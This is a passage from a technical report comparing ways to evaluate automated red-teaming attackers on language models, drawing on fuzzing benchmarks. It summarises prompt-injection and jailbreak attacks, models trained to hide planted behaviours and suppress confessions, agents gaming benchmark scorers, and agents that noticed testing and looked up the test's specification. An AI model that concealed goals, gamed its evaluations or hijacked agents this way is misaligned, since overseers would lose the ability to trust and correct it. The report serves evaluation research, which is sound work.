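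One way to count distinct weaknesses is to group attacks with similar meanings. Software turns each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and groups attacks whose similarity is above a cutoff. Tava used a cutoff of 0.95, where 1 is the highest possible similarity, and notes that two paraphrases of one template can fall below it. A lower cutoff would group more paraphrases together, but it would also merge different attacks on the same subject.

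One way to count distinct weaknesses is to group attacks that the same fix stops. The tester changes the target so that one attack stops working, then resends all the others. Any that also stop working belong to the same group as the first. Of the ways to group attacks, this is closest to what Klees and colleagues did.

The last rule comes closest to what a developer means by a flaw, but it works only when the fix is narrow, and retraining often isn't. In Tava's experiment, each round of training for the defending model could use up to 64 successful attacks at once, mixed with harmless requests so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. This may be a good way to make a model safer, but it can't show which attacks shared a flaw. A filter that blocked every message would be worse, since it would put all the attacks in one group.

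Randomness also makes the test slower. If an attack worked 40% of the time before the fix and fails ten times in a row afterward, luck is an unlikely explanation, because $0.6^{10}$ is about 0.6%. If the attack worked only 5% of the time, ten failures in a row would happen about 60% of the time even without a fix. The tester would need about 60 failures in a row to reject luck as the explanation at the usual 5% significance level.

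### How the grouping rule can reverse a ranking

Suppose attackers A and B try to hijack an agent that reads outside material, and the tester records these successes.

| Invented attack | Goal | Strategy | Where the agent read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leak a file | Story | Email |
| A2 | Leak a file | Story | Web page |
| A3 | Send money | Story | Email |
| A4 | Send money | Story | Web page |
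| A5 | Delete a file | Story | Calendar |
| A6 | Delete a file | Story | Email |
| B1 | Leak a file | Story | Attachment |
| B2 | Leak a file | False authority | Attachment |
| B3 | Send money | Translation | Attachment |
| B4 | Send money | Role play | Attachment |

A has more successes than B (six to four) and achieves more goals (three to two), but B uses more strategies (four to one). Grouping by fix can put either agent ahead, depending on which fix the developer chooses. If each fix filters one source of material, A's attacks need three fixes and B's need one. If each fix trains the model to resist one strategy, A's attacks need one fix and B's need four.

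A tester should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results, and base it on the repairs that the developer can make. It also helps to pool both attackers' successes before grouping them, and to hide which attacker produced each one. Pooling shows how many of the same weaknesses the two attackers found, which separate counts can't show.

Bhatt and colleagues report such a reversal. One agent with extra features found five verified attacks on GPT-4o-mini, all of one type, which made the model write data it shouldn't have. An ensemble of three different agents found two attacks of different types, one that wrote data and one that read a secret. The ensemble therefore leads when types are counted, even though it found fewer attacks. Each result comes from one random seed, so neither the lead in attacks nor the lead in types is reliable.

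The researchers then ran larger ensembles, giving each agent 60 seconds and its own seed. The number of attack types found reached four by 20 agents and stayed there up to 100 agents. Successful attacks rose from 10 to 54. The researchers interpreted the later attacks as duplicates of known types and concluded that a tester looking for new kinds of attack should stop at about 20 agents.

A filter on the target reduced the number of attack types the ensembles found but increased the number of attacks. With the filter on, ensembles of every size found only one type. At 50 agents, they found 27 attacks with the filter and 10 without it. The filter seems to have pushed the search towards the one type it couldn't block.

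The paper's list of 13 verified attacks doesn't include the 54, so readers can't tell how strictly the researchers checked them. The four types describe what the agent did, such as writing a file or running a command, not why the attack worked. Two attacks that write files may exploit different flaws, and all four types may come from one flaw, the model's tendency to follow instructions in material it reads. A plateau at four types is therefore weak evidence that 100 agents found no more weaknesses than 20 did. Any estimate of how many weaknesses remain would have the same problem, because it starts from a count of distinct ones.

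### Whether code coverage picks the same winner as bug counts

Counting bugs properly takes a lot of work, and many programs yield none. Fuzzing researchers therefore often compare fuzzers by code coverage, since a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested whether coverage works as a substitute for counting bugs. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 real programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Software using a method similar to stack hashing reduced these to 409, and two professional engineers reduced those to 235 distinct bugs. The fuzzers found no bugs in seven of the 24 programs.

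Coverage and the number of bugs found were strongly correlated on the programs with bugs. The average rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means that the two always rise together. But when the researchers ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs, the agreement between the two rankings was only about 0.50. For pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, the fuzzer with better coverage was worse at finding bugs on some programs, usually 10% to 20% of them, depending on the exact measures used.

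The first correlation is so high partly because it compares each fuzzer's coverage and bug count over time. Both can only increase during a run, so they tend to rise together. The correlation is therefore little help in judging which fuzzer is ahead, as these figures for two invented fuzzers show.

| Time | X, branches | X, bugs | Y, branches | Y, bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 1 | 1,050 | 0 |
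| 6 hours | 1,100 | 2 | 1,150 | 1 |
| 23 hours | 1,200 | 3 | 1,250 | 2 |

For each fuzzer, the correlation is perfect. Yet Y always has more coverage and X always has more bugs.

Reaching faulty code also isn't enough to expose the fault. A line that divides by a number may run a million times without trouble but crash when the number is zero. Within 15 minutes, the fuzzers in the experiment had taken most of the branches they would ever take, but they kept finding bugs for hours. Böhme and colleagues concluded that researchers should report both measures.

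A follow-up, *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), suggests that the bug counts caused much of the disagreement. Madadi, Lee and colleagues randomly split the test programs into two halves, ranked the fuzzers by the bugs they found in each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, averaging the result over up to 10,000 splits. They did this for nine of the fuzzers in FuzzBench's 2022 data and for eight fuzzers on Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs.

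| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement, FuzzBench | Agreement, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on half of the programs predicted its bug ranking on the other half better than the bugs it found on the first half did. This can happen because bugs are rare, and a fuzzer's rank can depend on which half contains the one program that suits it. With one program on each side, the agreement between bug rankings was 0.07.

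A standard correction for noise divides the agreement between two measures by the geometric mean of each measure's agreement with itself. For Magma it gives

$$\frac{0.61}{\sqrt{0.78\times0.60}}\approx0.89$$

and for FuzzBench it gives 1.13. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that with enough programs, coverage and bugs would rank these fuzzers in much the same order. Many of the fuzzers are variants of AFL, however, and all the programs are written in C or C++, so the result may not hold for very different tools.

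### How varied the attacks are

Many testers of language models measure the variety of their attacks instead of counting code branches, which isn't useful because the same code runs for every prompt. They usually turn the attacks into embeddings and average the distances between all pairs.

Tava used this method to follow attackers during training. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals before training and after every update. For each goal $b$, Tava calculated the average distance $d_b$ between the attacks, and then how much of the original spread remained:

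$$\text{spread retained}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

By the end of three training runs, the attackers had kept only 61% to 63% of their spread, but the share of goals they achieved on the first attempt against a fixed copy of the target had risen from almost nothing to between 58% and 85%. Spread therefore doesn't measure an attacker's strength. It might still indicate how many different weaknesses an attacker finds, but Tava didn't count those.

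Spread may be a poor substitute for counting distinct weaknesses. At the end of training, the three attackers had kept nearly the same spread, but the most common strategy made up 79% of successes in one run, 63% in another and 32% in the third. An attacker that relied mostly on one strategy thus got about the same score as one that used several. This evidence is only suggestive, because the strategy labels come from the same embedding software and nobody checked them by hand.

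Prompt length affects the score too. Longer attacks tended to be closer together even before training, and the attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the spread remained, so length may explain part of the fall.

Simple arithmetic shows another problem. Suppose attacker A makes ten successful attacks, five on each of two weaknesses, and the two groups are 0.6 apart. Attacker B makes two attacks on each of five weaknesses, and these groups are all 0.3 apart. If attacks on the same weakness are identical, the average distances are

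$$\text{A: }\frac{25\times0.6}{45}\approx0.33\qquad\qquad\text{B: }\frac{40\times0.3}{45}\approx0.27$$

because 25 of A's 45 pairs and 40 of B's join different weaknesses. A looks more varied although B found more than twice as many weaknesses. An attacker could also raise its score by changing the subject or adding unrelated text.

Some researchers count only successful attacks, which at least stops an attacker from scoring for varied failures. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025) runs three trials per goal and compares whole conversations from the successful ones, leaving out goals where all three trials failed. An attacker that achieves five goals in varied ways can therefore score higher than one that achieves those five in the same ways and also achieves 50 others with less variety.

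*PersonaTeaming* (2025) tries to isolate what made each attack work. It subtracts the embedding of the most similar failed prompt from that of each successful prompt, then measures how much these differences vary, in addition to measuring repeated words. If two attacks worked because of the same small change, their differences should be similar even when their subjects are not. This seems closer to measuring distinct weaknesses than plain spread does, but it depends on having failed prompts that closely resemble the successful ones. If an attacker's failed prompts are scattered, the differences will be larger, and much of each difference may have nothing to do with why the attack worked.

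The same doubt applies to variety in an attacker's actions. In Erdem's test, GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 attempts to break into one server, which Erdem interprets as better coverage of the ways in. But only 56 of the runs fully succeeded, so at least 42 of the paths never led to full success, and the others may have reached the same flaws in a different order. Erdem warns more convincingly that the most successful model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, never reused a stolen password on another service, so it would miss any weakness that required this, however often it succeeded.

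### Filling in a grid of categories

Another approach divides possible attacks into categories, such as types of harm and styles of attack, and checks how many an attacker has covered. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories an attacker has activated. This measure is easy to understand and draws attention to categories the attacker has missed entirely. With only six categories, however, two strong attackers may both get the maximum score. An attacker can also cover every category by exploiting a single flaw, using one template that works and inserting a request from each category.

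*ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an engine for finding prompt injections, sorts confirmed weaknesses in three ways: by their consequence, by the method of injection and by where the malicious text was placed. It then measures how evenly they are spread. One of its measures, the Gini–Simpson index, is the chance that two weaknesses drawn at random belong to different categories:

$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

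where $p_k$ is the share of weaknesses in category $k$. An attacker that finds one weakness in each of three categories scores 0.67. If it then finds nine more in the first category, its score falls to 0.29, although it has found everything it had before and more. An attacker could protect its score by stopping early in any category where it was doing well. The index is useful for describing a set of weaknesses, but a tester should always give the number of weaknesses beside it.

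### Activity inside the network

Testers with access to a model's internals can measure neuron coverage, a closer analogue of code coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this and four related measures on four older models. The tests started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of those questions or 500 jailbreak attacks. A good measure should rise for the attacks but barely change for the paraphrases, which test nothing new.

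The table gives the average rise in the models' attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another.

| Measure | 500 paraphrases added | 500 attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3% | 15% |
| Patterns of the most active neurons | 33% | 33% |

The second measure is useless here because it counts almost every input as new, so an attacker could keep raising it by rewording one question. Neuron coverage does much better, but other results from the same experiment make it unclear what it detects. Adding 500 harmful requests without a jailbreak raised neuron coverage by about 6%, twice as much as the paraphrases did, even though safety-trained models tend to refuse such requests. Attacks also raised it in the two models without safety training, which had no trained refusals to get past. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual wording of attacks may be part of the reason.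 If so, an attacker could raise its coverage with strange but harmless text.

They also used neuron coverage to guide a search. GPT-4 rewrote five jailbreak prompts over five rounds, and after each round the program kept the versions that added the most coverage. This search produced 32 successes, compared with 12 for a search that kept versions at random. But it already led by six to two in the first round, before coverage had affected which prompts GPT-4 rewrote, so some of the lead was probably luck. The researchers didn't group these successes either, so they may all exploit the same weakness.

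### Testing a substitute before relying on it

The method that Madadi and colleagues used on fuzzers would work for any of these measures. A tester would run perhaps ten attackers on a varied set of targets, group the successful attacks by fix, and rank the attackers by the substitute on half the targets and by distinct weaknesses on the other half. Using separate halves prevents one lucky discovery from raising both scores. The test should also compare finished attackers rather than one attacker at different stages of training, since two measures can rise or fall together during training for unrelated reasons.

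Grouping successful attacks by fix would take the most work. Targets with planted weaknesses would reduce that work, because the tester would already know which flaws were there. If a substitute predicted the number of weaknesses about as well as coverage predicts bugs, it would be worth using on targets where successes are too rare to count. Even then, it seems right to follow Klees and colleagues' advice for fuzzers and use the number of distinct flaws as the main measure, with coverage as a reasonable second.

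## Testing attackers on weaknesses planted in advance

When attackers A and B both failed on 29 of the company's 100 goals, nobody could say whether they had missed something or the target was sound. If the company plants weaknesses in a copy of the target, it knows that a failure to find one is a miss. It can then calculate an attacker's recall:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{planted weaknesses found}}{\text{planted weaknesses}}$$

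Unlike an attack success rate, recall doesn't count impossible goals against the attacker.

Knowing which weaknesses were planted also helps the company measure false alarms. Suppose it plants 20 weaknesses. Attacker A reports 50 weaknesses, including 12 of the planted ones, and attacker B reports 15, including 10 of the planted ones. A has higher recall (60% to B's 50%), but the company has to check 38 other reports from A and only 5 from B. Some of the 38 may be real weaknesses that nobody planted, so the company can't assume they are all false alarms. It can be sure of a false alarm only when an attacker reports a planted weakness in a copy of the target that doesn't contain it.

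Fuzzing researchers had the same need. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that without test programs whose bugs are known, neither the makers nor the users of a bug-finding tool can measure how often it misses bugs or raises false alarms.

### Artificial bugs and real bugs put back

LAVA automatically plants bugs in C programs. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. LAVA runs a program on a sample file and looks for bytes that the program reads but barely uses, so that changing them doesn't alter the program's path. It adds code that saves those bytes, then adds a comparison at a later point where the program reads or writes memory. If the saved bytes equal one particular number, the program uses the wrong memory address.

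LAVA-M, the best-known collection made this way, consists of four small Unix programs with 2,265 listed bugs, 2,136 of them in a program called who. According to *The LAVA Synthetic Bug Corpora* (2016), every listed bug comes with an input that triggers it.

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, used real bugs instead. They looked up old bug reports for seven widely used programs and restored 118 bugs by undoing the fixes by hand in the latest versions. Beside each bug they placed a check that records when a fuzzer reaches it, meaning that the program runs the faulty code, and when the fuzzer triggers it, meaning that the conditions for the fault are also met. One bug in the encryption library OpenSSL took every fuzzer about ten seconds to reach but up to 20 hours, on average, to trigger. If a fuzzer reaches many bugs but triggers few, its developer knows to work on how it meets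 those conditions.

Even when bugs are planted, it can be unclear how many of them can be triggered. Only 54 of Magma's 118 bugs had an input known to trigger them, and some of the rest may be impossible to trigger in the current versions of the programs. Over ten 24-hour runs, the best fuzzer triggered 37 bugs, which is 31% of the 118 but about 69% of the 54.

Planted bugs also go out of date. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 of the 138 bugs in an expanded version of Magma no longer fitted the programs because the surrounding code had changed. After repairs, the collection has 127 bugs in nine programs. In 24-hour tests, three fuzzers together reached 77 of these bugs and triggered 43, and AFL++ alone triggered 40.

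### Whether artificial bugs behave like natural ones

Klees and colleagues noted in 2018 that LAVA's creators had admitted early on that their bugs needed to look more like real ones. The difference between planted and real bugs matters for a comparison if it changes which fuzzer wins. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer ran the same seven fuzzers on LAVA-M and on Magma. The table shows how many different LAVA-M bugs four of the fuzzers triggered over ten 24-hour runs.

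| Program | Listed bugs | AFL | MOpt | AFL++ | Honggfuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base64 | 44 | 1 | 0 | 48 | 33 |
| md5sum | 57 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 29 |
| uniq | 28 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 13 |
| who | 2,136 | 1 | 1 | 819 | 750 |

MOpt triggered three bugs and AFL++ triggered 936. On Magma, MOpt and Honggfuzz were the two strongest fuzzers, and AFL++ did about as well as plain AFL on most programs. In Magma's seven-day runs, MOpt came first. LAVA-M therefore gives a badly misleading picture of MOpt, because its bugs all depend on matching one exact number, and AFL++ and Honggfuzz have special ways of finding such numbers. (AFL++ scored more than 100% on two programs, probably because the answer key lists only the bugs that LAVA's creators had confirmed.)

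*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) shows how narrow this skill is. The researchers tested eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and on programs from Rode0day, a bug-finding contest that mostly used newer versions of LAVA. In 24-hour runs, AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants that appear in each program, it found 655. The numbers that trigger the bugs are written in the program, so the list contained most of them.

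Geng and colleagues compared artificial bugs with 80 real vulnerabilities. Among the artificial bugs in LAVA-M, 92% of the comparisons an input has to pass involve 32-bit integers, compared with 17% in the real vulnerabilities, where about half involve single characters. In 61.8% of the real cases, the program transforms the input before comparing it, which rarely happens in LAVA's bugs. Geng and colleagues cite an experiment in which the fuzzer Angora found almost all of LAVA's bugs and another fuzzer, AFL, found fewer, but AFL found more than Angora when tested on some real vulnerabilities.

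The contest programs used by Bundt and colleagues also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and no fuzzer found any of them in more than 80 years of computing time. This result is weaker than it sounds because many of those bugs were practically impossible to find. Most go unnoticed without a memory-error detector, which the researchers hadn't switched on, and another 17 were in code that runs only with command-line options that nobody used in the tests.

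Their measurements of where the bugs lie are more convincing. In three programs, 172 of 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. LAVA can plant a bug only along a path that some sample file already takes, so its bugs end up near code that is often reached. Two natural bugs in one of the three programs, which identifies file types, were at least two functions away from the code fuzzers typically reach within an hour.

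Two bugs are a small sample. Google's fuzzing service had also been testing that program for years, so developers had presumably already fixed the natural bugs that were easier to find. A program that nobody has fuzzed might have natural bugs as shallow as the planted ones. Bundt and colleagues acknowledge this explanation, but reply that most software that matters for security has been through such testing.

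### Planting hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers plant weaknesses in a language model by training it, because it has no faulty line of code to restore. They then test auditing agents, which are automated attackers with the slightly different task of working out what is wrong with a model without being told which misbehaviour to look for.

Anthropic tested three such agents in July 2025. One of them, a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten cases, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 35% to 93%. A person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so the seven finds weren't fully automatic. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the agent had trouble with behaviours that are subtle or hard to bring out.

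The second agent investigated a single model with a hidden goal. It succeeded in 13% of runs, and in 42% when Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings. Anthropic warns that these results may be inflated because it had used the same model while developing the agent. The third agent wrote tests for a given behaviour. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, so this figure reflects both misses and false alarms.

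Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of targets. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each one in copies of Llama 3.3 70B in two ways:

- In transcript training, the model learns from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
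- In document training, the model learns from 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour, such as reports of tests in which the model showed it.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. In a blog post about the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models confessed on about 9% of test prompts after transcript training and 51% after document training. A model that confesses is too easy a target, so they added a second round of training, which also had two versions. In the first, the model imitates confessions that another model has rewritten so that they no longer reveal the behaviour. The second, called KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

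The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it can only set the target's system prompt and chat with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent has to give its ten best guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model checks them, and the run succeeds if any guess matches. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set.

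| What the agent has besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format, which may bring out things it has learned not to output as an assistant. The helper model writes many varied openings and returns all the results to the agent.

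Petri is an older auditing agent that turns short written instructions into long test conversations. The new agent received summaries of Petri's 50 most suspicious conversations with each target. It did worse overall than the default agent but better on one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which it identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with the default agent's 17. It identified a behaviour about animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with the default agent's 60. The 30.9% depends on both Petri's results and how well another agent used them, so it isn't Petri's own recall. Sheshadri and colleagues also say they used Petri's standard instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and weren't designed for this range of behaviours.

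### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on a target and had a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test made little difference to the agent's performance or made it worse.

In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without the helper model, it never used the tool. The version with the helper works much better, partly because it tries many openings at once instead of relying on the agent to keep trying.

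A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as the default agent did. In half of those runs, the agent used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the default agent almost never raised. Steering towards honesty had a similar effect, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

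Recognising evidence is also easier than interpreting it. The judge in the solo test knows the right answer and only has to check whether the output points to it, while the agent has to think of the answer. One planted behaviour was to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for flattery.

The same gap could affect a comparison between attackers A and B. If A produces better raw evidence and B produces clearer reports, which one scores higher depends on who reads their output. A company should score the whole process it intends to use, including the person or model that turns the attacker's output into a finding.

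### Why 56 models are fewer than 56 cases

The four models with the same behaviour have a lot in common. The default agent found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, so it must have done well on all four versions. Testing a fifth version would have taught the researchers little about how the agent handles other behaviours.

Treating all 896 runs as independent gives the default agent's 35.5% success rate a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is reasonable for a claim about these 56 models. For a claim about hidden behaviours in general, the sample size is closer to 14, the number of behaviours tested. Assuming success rates for individual behaviours have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin would be about 17 points.

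Comparisons between tools are more precise because every tool faces the same behaviours, but they still depend on which behaviours the researchers chose. Across all 896 runs, the default agent had about 41 more successes than the agent with Petri's transcripts. Changing one of the 14 behaviours could reverse that ranking. If the animal welfare behaviour were replaced with a second one that gave the same results as deferring to users, the default agent would have about 275 successes and the agent with Petri's transcripts about 281.

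By contrast, the lead for text completion with a helper is about 200 runs, so no single behaviour could explain it. But the researchers had developed their tools using 12 of the 56 models, which covered six of the behaviours, so a cleaner test would leave out those six behaviours.

### Real flaws in AI agents

The planted behaviours in AuditBench are artificial, like the bugs in LAVA-M. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real cases, as Magma does. Its benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench, contains 72 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. Some are ordinary software flaws, such as letting an outsider read private files. Others let a prompt injection change what the agent does with its tools.

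The attacker gets the project's source code and a running copy, but no description of the flaw. It must attack through an interface open to outsiders, and a separate program then checks whether the harm occurred. AgentXploit, the researchers' own attacker, succeeded on 59.3% of cases on average over three runs, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded on 38.4%. Both used the same model, but AgentXploit used far more tokens. When Codex got an equal token allowance, its rate rose to 46.3%, so the larger allowance accounts for about eight of the 21 percentage points between them.

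Knowing the flaws in advance lets the researchers see where AgentXploit fails, much as Magma separates reaching a bug from triggering it. When told what the flaw was, AgentXploit could exploit it in 88.0% of cases. When it had to find the flaw by reading the code, it identified it in 71.8%. In the first full run, 20 of its 29 failures happened because it never found the right path through the code.

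As with AuditBench, the cases are not fully independent, since 22 of the 72 come from one project. On the other 50, AgentXploit succeeded 24 times in the first run and Codex 14 times, so AgentXploit's lead doesn't come from that project alone. Both agents' success rates are much lower on these 50 than on all 72.

### Real findings outside the answer key

Recall counts only the weaknesses that testers know about, and attackers may find others. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted hidden triggers in language models. Each trigger was a string of text that made a model produce a particular output. Entrants had to recover these triggers, and they found strings that worked but that the organisers hadn't planted.

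Such a string gets no credit if the score is recall but full credit if the score is whether the string works, so an attacker could do very well on one score and badly on the other. Recall suits a developer who suspects that somebody has tampered with a model and wants to know exactly how, while the other score suits a developer who wants to know whether an outsider can get that output at all.

AgentXploit found eight vulnerabilities that matched none of the 72 answers, including ways to run commands or gain access without permission. Liang and colleagues left them out of its success rate. They also checked by hand all five of its reports for one project. Two were known vulnerabilities, one was a real problem outside the answer key, and two were wrong, so its precision on that project was 40% or 60%, depending on whether the extra finding counts. Five reports are too few for a general estimate,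 but they show how an incomplete answer key can make an attacker look less accurate than it is.

Magma has the same problem and handles it similarly. If a fuzzer triggers a bug that isn't on the list, Hazimeh and colleagues leave the bug out of the score, study it, and can add it to the collection for later tests. This keeps the scores comparable, but a fuzzer that is unusually good at finding new kinds of bugs gets no credit for them the first time.

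Extra findings are harder to deal with in AuditBench. The researchers didn't remove any odd behaviour that Llama 3.3 already had, so a run may count as a failure even though the agent correctly reported a flaw that nobody planted.

### Credit for many guesses

AuditBench gives its agent ten guesses and does not penalise wrong ones. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours and named the same ten every time, without ever speaking to the target, would succeed on ten of the 14, or 71%. That is better than any of the tools achieved.

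The real agent doesn't receive the list, so its score has some value. But a newer attacker might have learned the listed behaviours in training, because the list has been public since the benchmark came out and some of the behaviours had already appeared in Anthropic's 2025 tests.

Allowing ten guesses is defensible if a team has time to follow up ten leads on each model. The tester can also record each attacker's guesses in order and report how often the first guess is right, how often one of the first three is right, and so on. This would show whether attacker A finds more than attacker B or just guesses more widely.

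AuditBench's existing runs could provide a false-alarm rate. Only four of the 56 models have a planted tendency to flatter users. If an agent also guesses flattery on most of the other 52, its success on those four is weak evidence that it can detect flattery. Ordinary models flatter people too, so some of these guesses may be correct. The comparison should therefore include the unmodified Llama model.

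### Leaked answers and scores that an agent can game

Planting a weakness creates a record of the answer, which an attacker may find. Sometimes the record is in the target itself, like the trigger numbers in LAVA's programs. Magma's checks could have caused a similar leak. An ordinary if-statement for each check would have added a branch to the program, steering fuzzers that look for new branches towards the bug. To avoid this, Hazimeh and colleagues wrote the checks without branches. They concede that a fuzzer that tracks data could still detect the checks, and suggest repeating the test without them to see whether the results change.

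With language models, the answer may also be on the internet. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents that realised during a web research test that they were being tested, then searched for the test's specification. The flaws in AgentXploit-Bench were all public before the test. To check for memorised code, Liang and colleagues took 20 of the cases, renamed functions and variables, deleted comments and moved files. The share of flaws that AgentXploit identified fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%. This is good evidence that AgentXploit doesn't rely on familiar names, but the underlying model may still remember what kind of flaw a project once had. Such knowledge probably affects the 59.3% more than the comparison with Codex, which ran on the same model.

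One remedy is to plant new weaknesses for every test. The LAVA paper, *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016), describes a plan to supply developers with fresh sets of unknown bugs on demand and grade the results automatically. Automatic planting is well suited to this, whereas each of Magma's bugs took careful work by hand, and training a new set of models for AuditBench takes time and computing power.

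An attacker can also get a high score by exploiting the test instead of the target. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program called BenchJack that searches tests of AI agents for ways to score well without doing the tasks. It found a working method for each of ten popular tests of skills such as programming and web browsing, and on nine it got a nearly perfect score without completing a single task. A common fault was that the agent could influence the part of the system that decided its score.

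None of these ten tests measures red teaming, but the risk of cheating is likely to be higher in red teaming because a good attacker is good at finding weaknesses in software. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the test environment has to be more secure than the target, because otherwise the environment is easier to attack. An agent can also cheat by accident. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent writes a testing program with a bug, the program crashes, and the agent gets credit for finding a flaw in the target.

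AgentXploit-Bench guards against this by running the attacker and the target separately and keeping the final check out of the attacker's reach. On four tests without fatal design flaws, Wang and colleagues used repeated rounds of attack and repair to cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to below 10%. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest paying for an attack on the test itself. If an agent told to cheat can't do so for, say, $10,000, and honest attempts cost less than that, high scores are more likely to be genuine. The canaries they recommend for detecting leaked training data can also reveal cheating. The tester hides a random string where an honest attacker has no reason to look, and should discard the score if that string appears in the attacker's output.

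### How far the results carry over

Even with a secret answer key and a secure test, an attacker's recall may depend on how the testers planted the weaknesses. With a helper model, the text-completion tool identified 86.6% of behaviours in document-trained models after the milder training against confession, and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% for transcript-trained models. The tool probably does better on document-trained models because they learned the behaviour from documents and readily produce similar ones. On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 added tools made the default agent do worse, and none improved its result by more than 2.1 percentage points.

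A weakness that arises by accident in ordinary training has no set of documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their four kinds of model is most like a future model with a natural flaw, and they recommend testing tools on all four. They also warn that all their models may be too easy a test, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces inside it.

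Bundt and colleagues call it simplistic to conclude that artificial bugs are useless. Testers can produce them in large numbers with little effort and use them to learn which features of a fuzzer matter. In their experiments, the fuzzer QSYM found the most bugs on 10 of 16 programs, probably because it can work out what input will satisfy a comparison in the code. For language models, the alternative to using an auditing agent has been to ask human experts to audit a model with a known flaw. Experts are scarce and can't retake a test once they know the answer, whereas an agent can repeat it hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts.

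Using real flaws avoids the artificiality, but it favours attackers that work like the methods that found those flaws, as Bundt and colleagues point out. Magma partly relied on fuzzers to prove that its bugs could be triggered, and accepts that this may favour bugs that fuzzers can find. It argues that this bias is harmless because any new way to trigger a bug is added to the collection. That helps only once some tool has triggered the bug, so the hardest bugs may stay unproven for years.

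Failing to find planted weaknesses is often more informative than finding them. All seven fuzzers in the original Magma test consistently found the same 17 easy bugs within 24 hours, and Hazimeh and colleagues suggest using these as a minimum standard. A new fuzzer that misses them probably has a fault, even if the rest of the collection is unrealistic, but finding them all is much weaker evidence of how it would do on a well-tested program.

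A company comparing attackers A and B could plant each weakness in at least two ways and add some real ones, such as flaws it has since fixed that remain in a saved older version of the target. It should then report recall separately for each planting method and for the real weaknesses. If A leads in every group, its lead is unlikely to come from the method of planting. If A leads only on weaknesses planted through document training, the result mostly reflects that method and gives the company very little basis for choosing an attacker.

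## Estimating the weaknesses that no attacker has found

Planted weaknesses show how often an attacker misses flaws that its testers know about. For flaws that nobody knows about, a company usually has only the attacker's record of successes and failures. Statisticians can draw some conclusions from that record, but only if they make strong assumptions about how the attacker searches.

### When every attempt fails

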